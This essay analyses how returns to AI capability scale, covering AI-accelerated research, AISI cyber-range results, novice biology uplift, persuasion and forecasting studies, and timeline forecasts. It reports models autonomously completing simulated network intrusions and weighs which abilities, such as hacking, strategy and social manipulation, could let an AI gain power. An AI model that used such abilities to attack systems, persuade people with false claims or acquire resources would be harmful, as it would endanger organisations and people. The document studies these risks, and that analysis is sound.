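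The polls give little sign that the loop has crossed the threshold. The answers had doubled from about 6 a few months earlier. If that took four months, and Anthropic's models improved at twice Epoch AI's usual 14 points a year, the answers doubled over about 9 points, a return of 7 to 8% a point. This is no higher than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, though the polls are too rough to rule out a rise in the return. A loop below the threshold could also roughly double the pace of progress while staff and compute keep growing.

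### How many abilities does AI research need?

Even "narrow" capability in AI research covers many different tasks. The O\*NET database of jobs is too coarse to track them, since it lists only 15 broad tasks for computer and information research scientists. Epoch AI therefore compiled its own list, a first attempt based on published work and brainstorming. It has more than 60 tasks in six categories and scores each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. An earlier interview study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, also identified six areas of work: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work.

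Many tasks in AI research draw on the same abilities. A model that is good at writing prototypes, for example, is usually also good at making existing code faster. The number of tasks matters more for the speed of research than for the range of abilities it needs. Suppose research consists of 60 equally long tasks done one after another, and AI reduces the time for some of them to zero. Automating 30 tasks makes research twice as fast, automating 48 makes it five times as fast, and automating 59 makes it 60 times as fast. Within AI research, as in the economy, most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. A loop in which AI speeds up AI research therefore still needs breadth, though far less than the whole economy does.

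So far, AI does much better on some of these tasks than on others. According to Anthropic, AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had saturated the test. Reproducing a paper's results is mostly engineering, because the question and the right answer already exist.

Open questions are a harder test. Si and colleagues (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues review, found that AI's ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's. But *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, and Cunningham and colleagues report that it found weaknesses in both execution and taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Four attempts are very few, but they suggest that better engineering alone would not be enough to automate research.

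Other evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions that come up during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. But making a good decision at a single point is easier than running a project, which also requires noticing that a decision is needed and dropping an idea after weeks of work if the results don't support it.

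*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that large research projects contain a lot of "dark matter", work that fits no neat category, so some of the work may not be on any list. It predicts that, for now, people and AI working together will speed up research more than AI working alone. People supply the abilities that AI lacks, so the loop can run before AI has all of them, but only as fast as people can read the results and decide what to try next.

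## Does advantage over rivals come from depth, breadth or a lead?

A laboratory gains from faster research whatever its competitors do. In a conflict, the result also depends on the opponent's abilities, and often on whether a plan works all the way to the end. Hacking is the best-measured example, because researchers can let an AI attack a simulated network and measure how far it gets.

### Half an attack and a whole one

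The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10.

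Mythos Preview's first result was 38% better than Opus 4.6's when measured in steps. But an attacker who wants the data at the end of the chain would have got it 30% of the time with Mythos Preview and never with Opus 4.6. The range's scoring obscures this difference because it groups the steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each one, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains. A partial attack can still be useful, since an attacker could sell passwords collected on the way, or a human expert could take over where the AI got stuck.

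Some steps seem to be much harder than others. If all 32 were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of the time. Opus 4.6 never finished in ten attempts, although there would be a 9% chance of that even if the steps were equally hard. On a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the range barely tested its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version solved that range in 3 of 10 attempts.

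The newest result looks even more like a jump. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the network. But AISI tested only three models, and one with ability between GPT-5.6 Sol's and GPT-6 Astra's might have succeeded half the time.

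### What the simulations leave out

The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model can fail and try again. At a success rate of 3 in 10, a model would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. On a real network, the first failure might alert the security team and make later attempts harder.

Zero Energy has automated protection, but nobody responds to its alerts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. The network is small and has no cloud services, one standard Windows protection was off, and a setup error let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that restrict public versions of the models. But larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results, and AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The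 Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)).

Difficulty avoiding detection may limit AI models in cyberattacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers tests by the security company Irregular in September, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but scored 52% for evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not succeed in any attack on fully hardened targets. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that earlier models left warning signs when they faced defences.

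If evasion has improved less than other skills, a range without human defenders doesn't test the ability most likely to hold a model back, and Zero Energy overstates how much has changed for organisations with a good security team. It may be a fair guide for organisations without one. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

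### Do safety thresholds show that consequences jump?

AI developers' safety policies treat some gains in capability as far more important than others. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a Critical level for cyber capability, which OpenAI has applied to GPT-6 Astra. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in hardened systems and turn them into working attacks without help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

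Crossing such a threshold triggers stricter precautions, while an equal gain below it may change nothing. This makes most sense if the possible harm jumps near the threshold, but a policy can need a clear line even where harm rises smoothly. A speed limit of 50 doesn't imply that driving at 51 is much more dangerous than driving at 49. The thresholds therefore show what developers worry about, but they are weak evidence about the shape of the returns. They also depend on loosely defined terms such as "hardened". GPT-6 Astra broke into every network that AISI called hardened, but into none of the targets that Irregular called fully hardened.

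### Knowledge without laboratory skill

Unlike an attack on a computer network, many dangerous projects require manual work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best AI models of mid-2025, without safety filters. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

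Similar models beat experts on written tests about laboratory work, so doing well on those tests was not enough. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements better than text can. But the models also made factual mistakes, often giving participants the wrong sequences and materials for assembling pieces of DNA. We therefore can't tell from the trial how much of the failure came from participants' lack of manual skill and how much from bad advice.

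AI may still have helped. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. As with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, partial progress did not lead to completion.

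These models are now more than a year old, and other evidence is less reassuring. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. That fits the trial, since writing a plan depends mostly on knowledge. AISI also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which fits the trial less well.

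### Which abilities would give an AI system power?

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes a threshold at which an AI agent beats the best human groups at strategic action. Such an agent would need the kind of skill that leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen have. The essay claims that AI agents can't threaten humanity's survival until they reach roughly human level at strategic action, and that the danger would probably follow soon after.

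Reaching the threshold takes resources as well as skill. An agent on a laptop with no money doesn't reach it, however well it plans. A commenter argues that even the most capable groups of people achieve little without resources, but that an AI with better strategy than humans and $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage. Better planning is therefore more useful to an agent that controls more resources.

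People's own AI tools would raise the level an agent has to beat, so another commenter asks whether people could stay safe by keeping that level permanently out of reach. The essay's author thinks this is possible in principle but doesn't count on it, because AI agents could adopt most of the same tools and methods. Exceptions would be changes to people themselves, such as brain-computer implants.

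In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a broader list of six abilities that would be strategically important if an AI far surpassed people in them.

| Ability | What an AI could gain from it |
|---|---|
| Improving intelligence | Greater ability in everything else |
| Strategy | Distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Support from people, firms and governments |
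| Hacking | Computers, money and control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance and other new technology |
| Economic productivity | Money to buy influence and resources |

Some of Bostrom's six abilities can substitute for one another, since an AI can buy computers with either stolen or earned money. Others are complements, since money is little help to an agent that doesn't know how to use it. Bostrom left open whether an AI could have one of the six for long without acquiring the rest.

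Researchers can test hacking and paid work fairly directly, and they have run experiments on persuasion. Strategy over several years is much harder to test, because each trial would take years and need capable opponents. We therefore know least about the ability that *Not all capabilities will be created equal* treats as decisive.

### How much is a lead worth?

Chess ratings show how advantage differs from ability. In the Elo system, a player's expected score depends only on *d*, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

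*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If both players improve by 200 points, their expected scores stay the same, although both play much better chess. The next table assumes that games are independent and never end in a draw.

| Lead in points | Expected score in one game | Chance of winning most of nine games | Chance of winning ten games in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
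| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 64% | 81% | 1% |
| 400 | 91% | 99.9% | 39% |
| 800 | 99% | nearly 100% | 91% |

A growing lead over a rival can bring diminishing or increasing returns, depending on the contest. In a single game, the first 100 points of lead add 14 percentage points to the chance of winning, while going from 400 to 800 adds only 8. Over nine games, even a 100-point lead usually decides the match. But a bank that has to repel ten attacks in a row needs a far bigger lead, and going from 400 to 800 points raises its chance of success more than the first 400 points did.

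Nobody knows how many rating points an upgrade to an AI model is worth in a real conflict. But the formula suggests that better AI need not favour attackers, because neither side gains an advantage if both improve equally. The firms at risk are those that don't improve while attackers do. AISI notes that defenders using recent models have reported significant advances in finding flaws.

### Do smaller developers catch up?

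Diminishing returns to compute could make leads hard to keep. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training a model with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times as much each year. Better chips and algorithms make each dollar go 3.9 times as far every year, for both of them. A model's test loss is

*L* = 1.7 + 1070 · *C*^(−0.155),

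where *C* is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. No amount of compute can push the loss below 1.7. The leader gets close to that floor first, and the small developer then closes in on the leader.

| Years | Leader's spending | Difference in loss | Small developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
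| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |

The difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader ends up spending 340,000 times as much. This is the convergence in the paper's argument. But the last column, calculated from the same formula, measures the lead in years, and by that measure the small developer falls further behind. After ten years, it has only reached the level the leader passed in year five.

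A small difference in loss can also matter a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues extend the model to tasks that need several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer. They concede that tiny differences might decide adversarial contests, as in a running race, and that their model may not apply to AI trained by trial and error rather than on a fixed body of human text. The model also assumes that everyone gets better algorithms at the same time, but a company that keeps its discoveries secret could improve faster than its rivals for the same money.

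Their data are mixed. Among models that cost users between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the best have come very close to the best models overall. But when they compare models by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seems to have stayed the same or grown.

### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models give a more direct measure of how quickly frontier abilities spread, because anyone can download and run them. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them, from the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek, with older closed models. The open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI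 index and finds a gap at the upper end of AISI's 2026 range.

The lag seems to be longer for tasks that need many abilities. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short tests of single hacking skills. On The Last Ones, a simulated long attack, it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. We would expect this if small weaknesses add up over a long attack, although AISI considers the comparison weaker evidence because it uses few ranges.

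For general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that several leading open models came out roughly two to six months after a public closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. These figures probably understate the leaders' advantage, because companies can use a new model internally before releasing it. They also don't show whether a developer with $1,000 can keep up, since the companies behind the best open models spend far more than that.

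A lead of a few months can determine whether a model can finish a task at all. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview in April, and only Mythos Preview could finish The Last Ones. The difference in ability that a lag represents also depends on how fast models are improving. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a leader that is four to seven months ahead can finish tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its rivals can. If progress sped up, the same lag would mean a larger difference.

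### When a short lead might be enough

A short lead could become decisive if AI speeds up AI research. In a hypothetical case, two laboratories follow the same accelerating path, and each one's efficiency is inversely proportional to the time left until some future date, which falls six months later for the rival than for the leader. The leader's relative advantage grows even though the gap in time stays the same. Two years before its date, the leader is 1.25 times as efficient as its rival. Six months before, it is twice as efficient, and one month before, seven times.

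This requires the feedback to be strong enough to sustain itself, which nobody has shown. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March, but that people remain central to the work. A leader also needs to keep its discoveries secret, because a rival that can copy them within weeks is no longer six months behind.

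The value of a lead also depends on how quickly its owner can use it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a three-month lead leaves time for many attacks. The same lead gives defenders with early access to the model time to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers can exploit them with an open model. But three months is far too short to build a chip factory or train an army, so an advantage that depends on either would need a much longer lead.

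## Does intelligence itself run into limits?

A lead in AI ability is worth having only while better thinking keeps producing better results. Some researchers doubt that this will continue for much longer, because even a perfect thinker can't extract more information from evidence than the evidence contains. If people are already close to that limit, AI that reasons better than they do will get only slightly better results.

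### Is there a best possible intelligence?

In March 2026 posts quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, the AI researcher François Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He argued that people wrongly imagine it as a quantity without an upper limit, like height. This builds on his 2019 paper, which defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills on unknown tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*.

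Suppose one player needs 1,000 rounds to master a new card game and another needs 50. The second player turns experience into skill 20 times as efficiently. But if nobody could work out the game from fewer than 40 rounds, even the best possible learner would be only 1.25 times as efficient as the second player. Chollet compares progress near such a limit to making a ball rounder, where further polishing changes little once the ball is nearly a sphere. He accepts that individual people fall somewhat short of the limit and that machines will have advantages in speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

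There must be some limit to how well any learner can do on a given task with a given body of evidence. The claim that people are close to that limit is controversial. It is hard to check because nobody knows how the best possible learner would do on most real tasks. Results can also keep growing after efficiency reaches its limit. No engine can turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into work, but a country can get more work done by building more engines.

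### Errors that nobody can avoid

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about particular tasks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will far surpass people at relatively few real-world thinking tasks, as it has in chess. At many others, chance causes some "irreducible error", and they believe people already perform close to the limit this sets.

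For predictions, we can write the irreducible part down. If an event has a probability *p* given everything a forecaster could know, and the forecaster predicts it with probability *q*, the average squared error (called the Brier score) is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Better judgement can shrink only the second term. If the true probability is 70% and a forecaster says 60%, the score is 0.21 + 0.01, so a perfect forecaster, who would say 70%, would improve it by less than 5%.

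But the irreducible part depends on what information is available. A doctor who knows only a patient's age can't beat the average for that age, but a blood test makes better predictions possible. Collecting facts takes time and money, and thinking can't replace it. Smith quotes the writer Clifford Sosin, who argues that a smarter reasoner is better at filling the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new facts. Sosin thinks this is why AI has done so well at mathematics and coding, where the gaps are easy to fill and the answers are easy to check.

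A smarter reasoner can at least choose more useful facts to collect. Suppose a prize is hidden at random in one of a million boxes, and a player may ask yes-or-no questions about where it is. Someone who asks about one box at a time needs about 500,000 questions on average. Someone who halves the remaining boxes with each question needs about 20. Intelligence helps a great deal here, but only up to a point, because no strategy can average noticeably fewer than 20 questions.

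Chaos limits prediction even when data are plentiful. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the current state grow exponentially. If a forecast's error doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, the forecast lasts about ten days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would add only another ten. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit for weather forecasts at about 15 days.

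Most people are far from the limit in forecasting world events, though the best forecasters may be close to it. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues on superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

### What is a more accurate prediction worth?

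Even without irreducible error, each improvement in accuracy may be worth less than the one before. Suppose a gambler can bet on yes-or-no events at even odds, so that a $1 bet wins or loses $1. With accuracy *p*, the average profit is 2*p* − 1 dollars. Each step in the table except the last halves the errors. The last column shows the typical result if the gambler instead starts with $1 and repeatedly bets the share of their money that makes it grow fastest.

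| Accuracy | Average profit on a $1 bet | Typical result of ten reinvested bets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $1 |
| 75% | $0.50 | $3.70 |
| 87.5% | $0.75 | $24 |
| 93.75% | $0.875 | $99 |
| 100% | $1 | $1,024 |

With a fixed stake, the first halving of the error rate adds 50 cents to the average profit, the second adds 25 and the third adds 12.5. A perfect forecaster would earn only twice as much as one who is right 75% of the time. With reinvestment, each halving adds more than the last, as long as someone keeps accepting the bets. A limit on accuracy limits returns in both cases. If chance made it impossible to be right more than 80% of the time, the average profit on a $1 bet could not exceed 60 cents, and ten reinvested bets would typically turn $1 into about $7.

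A small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot against an opponent who lacks it. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, who found that the prediction markets of 2010 beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. These percentages refer to root-mean-squared error, the square root of the Brier score, which changes little when forecasts improve, so they may not mean that the simple models were close to the limit. If home teams win 60% of matches, predicting 60% instead of 50% reduces this error by only 2%, from 0.50 to 0.49. But someone who knows this and bets on home teams at even odds would earn an average of 20 cents per dollar bet. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, leans about 70 to 30 towards thinking that forecasts can get much better than today's best.

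### Returns to thinking in evolution and history

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argues from human evolution that the returns to thinking did not fall sharply beyond the chimpanzee's level. Human brains are only three to four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, but people have achieved incomparably more. If the returns had fallen sharply, the benefits of larger brains would not have outweighed the extra food they required, and our ancestors' brains would have stopped growing much earlier. He also argues that people have sustained rapid technological growth with brains that hardly changed, and that progress should have been faster still if researchers' minds had improved along with their computers.

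This is good evidence that returns did not collapse on the way to human intelligence, but it doesn't show what happens beyond it. Human brains eventually stopped evolving to be larger, perhaps because the returns to thinking had fallen or because the drawbacks of a larger brain had become too great. For example, large heads make births dangerous, a constraint that doesn't apply to data centres.

It is also unclear how much of humanity's success comes from individual intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, and attribute most of their greater power to knowledge and technology. A person who grew up without language or tools would probably achieve very little. Many people shared what they learned over many generations, so history is at least as strong evidence for high returns to accumulated knowledge as for high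 returns to thinking.

### More thinkers instead of better ones

Smith accepts that individual reasoning may reach its limit near the human level, but argues that AI could transform production anyway. One reason is that AI agents can be copied. A country can't quickly add people, but it can use part of its output to build data centres and run more agents. He compares this to finding a way to make more land in any city.

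Another reason is that AI could learn skills that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, no single employee knows how the company does it, because the method consists of many small techniques spread across its workforce. He suggests that a firm could record everything its workers and machines do, and that AI could use the recordings to propose and test small improvements much faster than people can.

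Smith's most speculative reason is that there may be what he calls cloud laws, regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain but simple enough for AI to use. Language may be an example. Linguists never found simple rules that could produce normal conversation, but language models learned to produce it from huge amounts of text. Smith suggests that economies, plasmas or turbulent air might obey similar laws.

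These advantages come from running many copies, working faster and taking in a wider range of data. None of them requires AI to reason more deeply than the best people about a problem they both understand. Smith's reply is therefore an argument for returns to breadth and scale, and it could be right even if depth of reasoning has a limit.

Some of his reasons are also less secure than others. Copying has diminishing returns if Ord is right that doubling the number of agents raises output by only 40 to 60%, and copies of an AI can't do physical work without robots. Recording a factory would produce new facts, which answers Sosin's objection, but each experiment on a production line would still take as long as the chemistry or the machinery requires. Language models learned from an enormous written record, and few other phenomena have a comparable one. If cloud laws do exist, Chollet would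 be wrong that people with ordinary tools could match AI by working together.

### Are AI forecasters better than people?

Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to be near the limit at two tasks, one of which was forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at this, particularly teams with simple automated tools.

People were clearly better than AI at forecasting until recently. The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared AI bots with its professional forecasters on the same questions. The professionals led by 11 points on its scoring scale in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals still led but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

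AI seems to have caught up faster than that on some tests. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well AI systems and people predict future events. In spring 2026, superforecasters had a Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.039 on questions from prediction markets, compared with 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In July, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Parity here means the scores were statistically indistinguishable, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

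On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds. AIs also took second and fifth place. Entrants had to forecast things such as the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million in total.

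The win does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, they competed as individuals, and only some of the questions were geopolitical. The Cup also covers only four months, while many institutions need forecasts for years ahead. Parity on ForecastBench could mean that the best people and the best AIs are both close to the limit, or that AI is briefly level with people on its way to much better forecasts. If AI keeps improving and superforecasters do not, people can't have been near the limit.

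The AIs in these tests may not be making independent forecasts. ForecastBench shows them the current market price for some questions, and a system can do well by repeating it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but an independent analysis, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), supports its concern. Dominus examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Among those with enough results, 442 did worse than the market price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median and one AI system came closest.

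That result could mean market prices are near the limit of what anyone can know, but trading profits are evidence against this. FutureSearch, a start-up, increased a $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi by about 6% between June and September by betting where its AI disagreed with the price. A developer at another start-up, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That return is the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme case selected from a great many traders, and luck probably contributed. Even real skill at beating prices might consist of reading the news sooner than other traders.

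Speed and capacity seem to be AI's main advantages. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, still rates AI's judgement below people's, but reports that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. A human forecaster would usually guess instead, because checking takes too long.

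Better scores on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to the questions that matter most for decisions. A government wants to know how a policy would change the crime rate, not only what the rate will be. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI has improved since then but is still behind the best superforecasters.

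### Is AI more persuasive than experts?

The other task that Narayanan and Kapoor named was persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The largest relevant study is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, mainly from AISI and the University of Oxford. It included four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

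The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers paid prizes of up to £1,000 to the best performers in every group except the random one. The debaters chose the topics and got about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
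|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The best person was still an estimated 4 points below the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to people.

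Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made only about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, opinion change rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so additional claims had diminishing returns. The gap between the slowed and the normal AI works out at about 2.6 points for each doubling of claims. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive.

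Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks, but here it seems to account for AI's entire advantage. The finding also partly supports them, because an AI limited to human speed was no better than a coached champion, as we would expect if the best people were already near the limit for a short message. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the AI had instructions to persuade by supplying information, which works better in long messages. A model trained to persuade in 50 words might do better.

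In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

However, giving up to £1 to charity hardly goes against a person's own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted this kind of test in advance, because people often donate voluntarily and giving a small sum is weak evidence of whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. Their literal prediction therefore remains untested. The AI's effect on opinion also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so a friend, a doctor or an experienced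 negotiator might do better than the debaters.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", but these results don't support so strong a claim. Neither prediction appears in the titles of the main essays that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance*, which covers the period up to August 2026. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expects AI's effects to take decades because there are many bottlenecks between better AI and its use. That argument could hold even if both predictions failed. Their original essay also doesn't settle how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration or limited patience. An AI that wins by writing five times as much as a debater may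 be exploiting such a weakness.

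## How do forecasts turn ability into predicted consequences, and how have they fared?

Narayanan expects AI's effects on society as a whole to take decades, while some forecasters expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. The second forecast is about only one kind of work, so someone who thinks AI will master research long before it masters everything else could accept both.

### Different dates for different breadths

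AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives predicted dates for the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a much broader milestone would arrive, AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

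The forecasts also have different conditions. The panel's dates apply only if most panelists come to agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median panelist thought 80% likely. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so the median would be later without the condition. AI Futures Project now assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. In its August *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the group acknowledges that its earlier forecasts were unclear about this.

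The difference in breadth directly explains only a small part of the gap. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland expected superintelligence within about two years of full coding automation, and Kokotajlo expected it within about one. Adding those intervals to their April medians gives dates of about 2029 and 2032 for AI that would easily meet the panel's definition. Those dates are still nearly two decades before the panel's. The bigger disagreement is about whether AI that automates research would soon gain the other abilities too.

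Experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A single median date, such as 2050, doesn't show how much the experts disagree or how unsure each of them is.

### When a consequence needs several abilities

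Suppose a job requires five abilities, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. The chance of having all five by then is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, if they arrive independently, and 50% if they always arrive together. The middle column of the table shows an intermediate case, in which the arrival dates follow bell curves and half of the variance in each date comes from a shared cause, such as investment.

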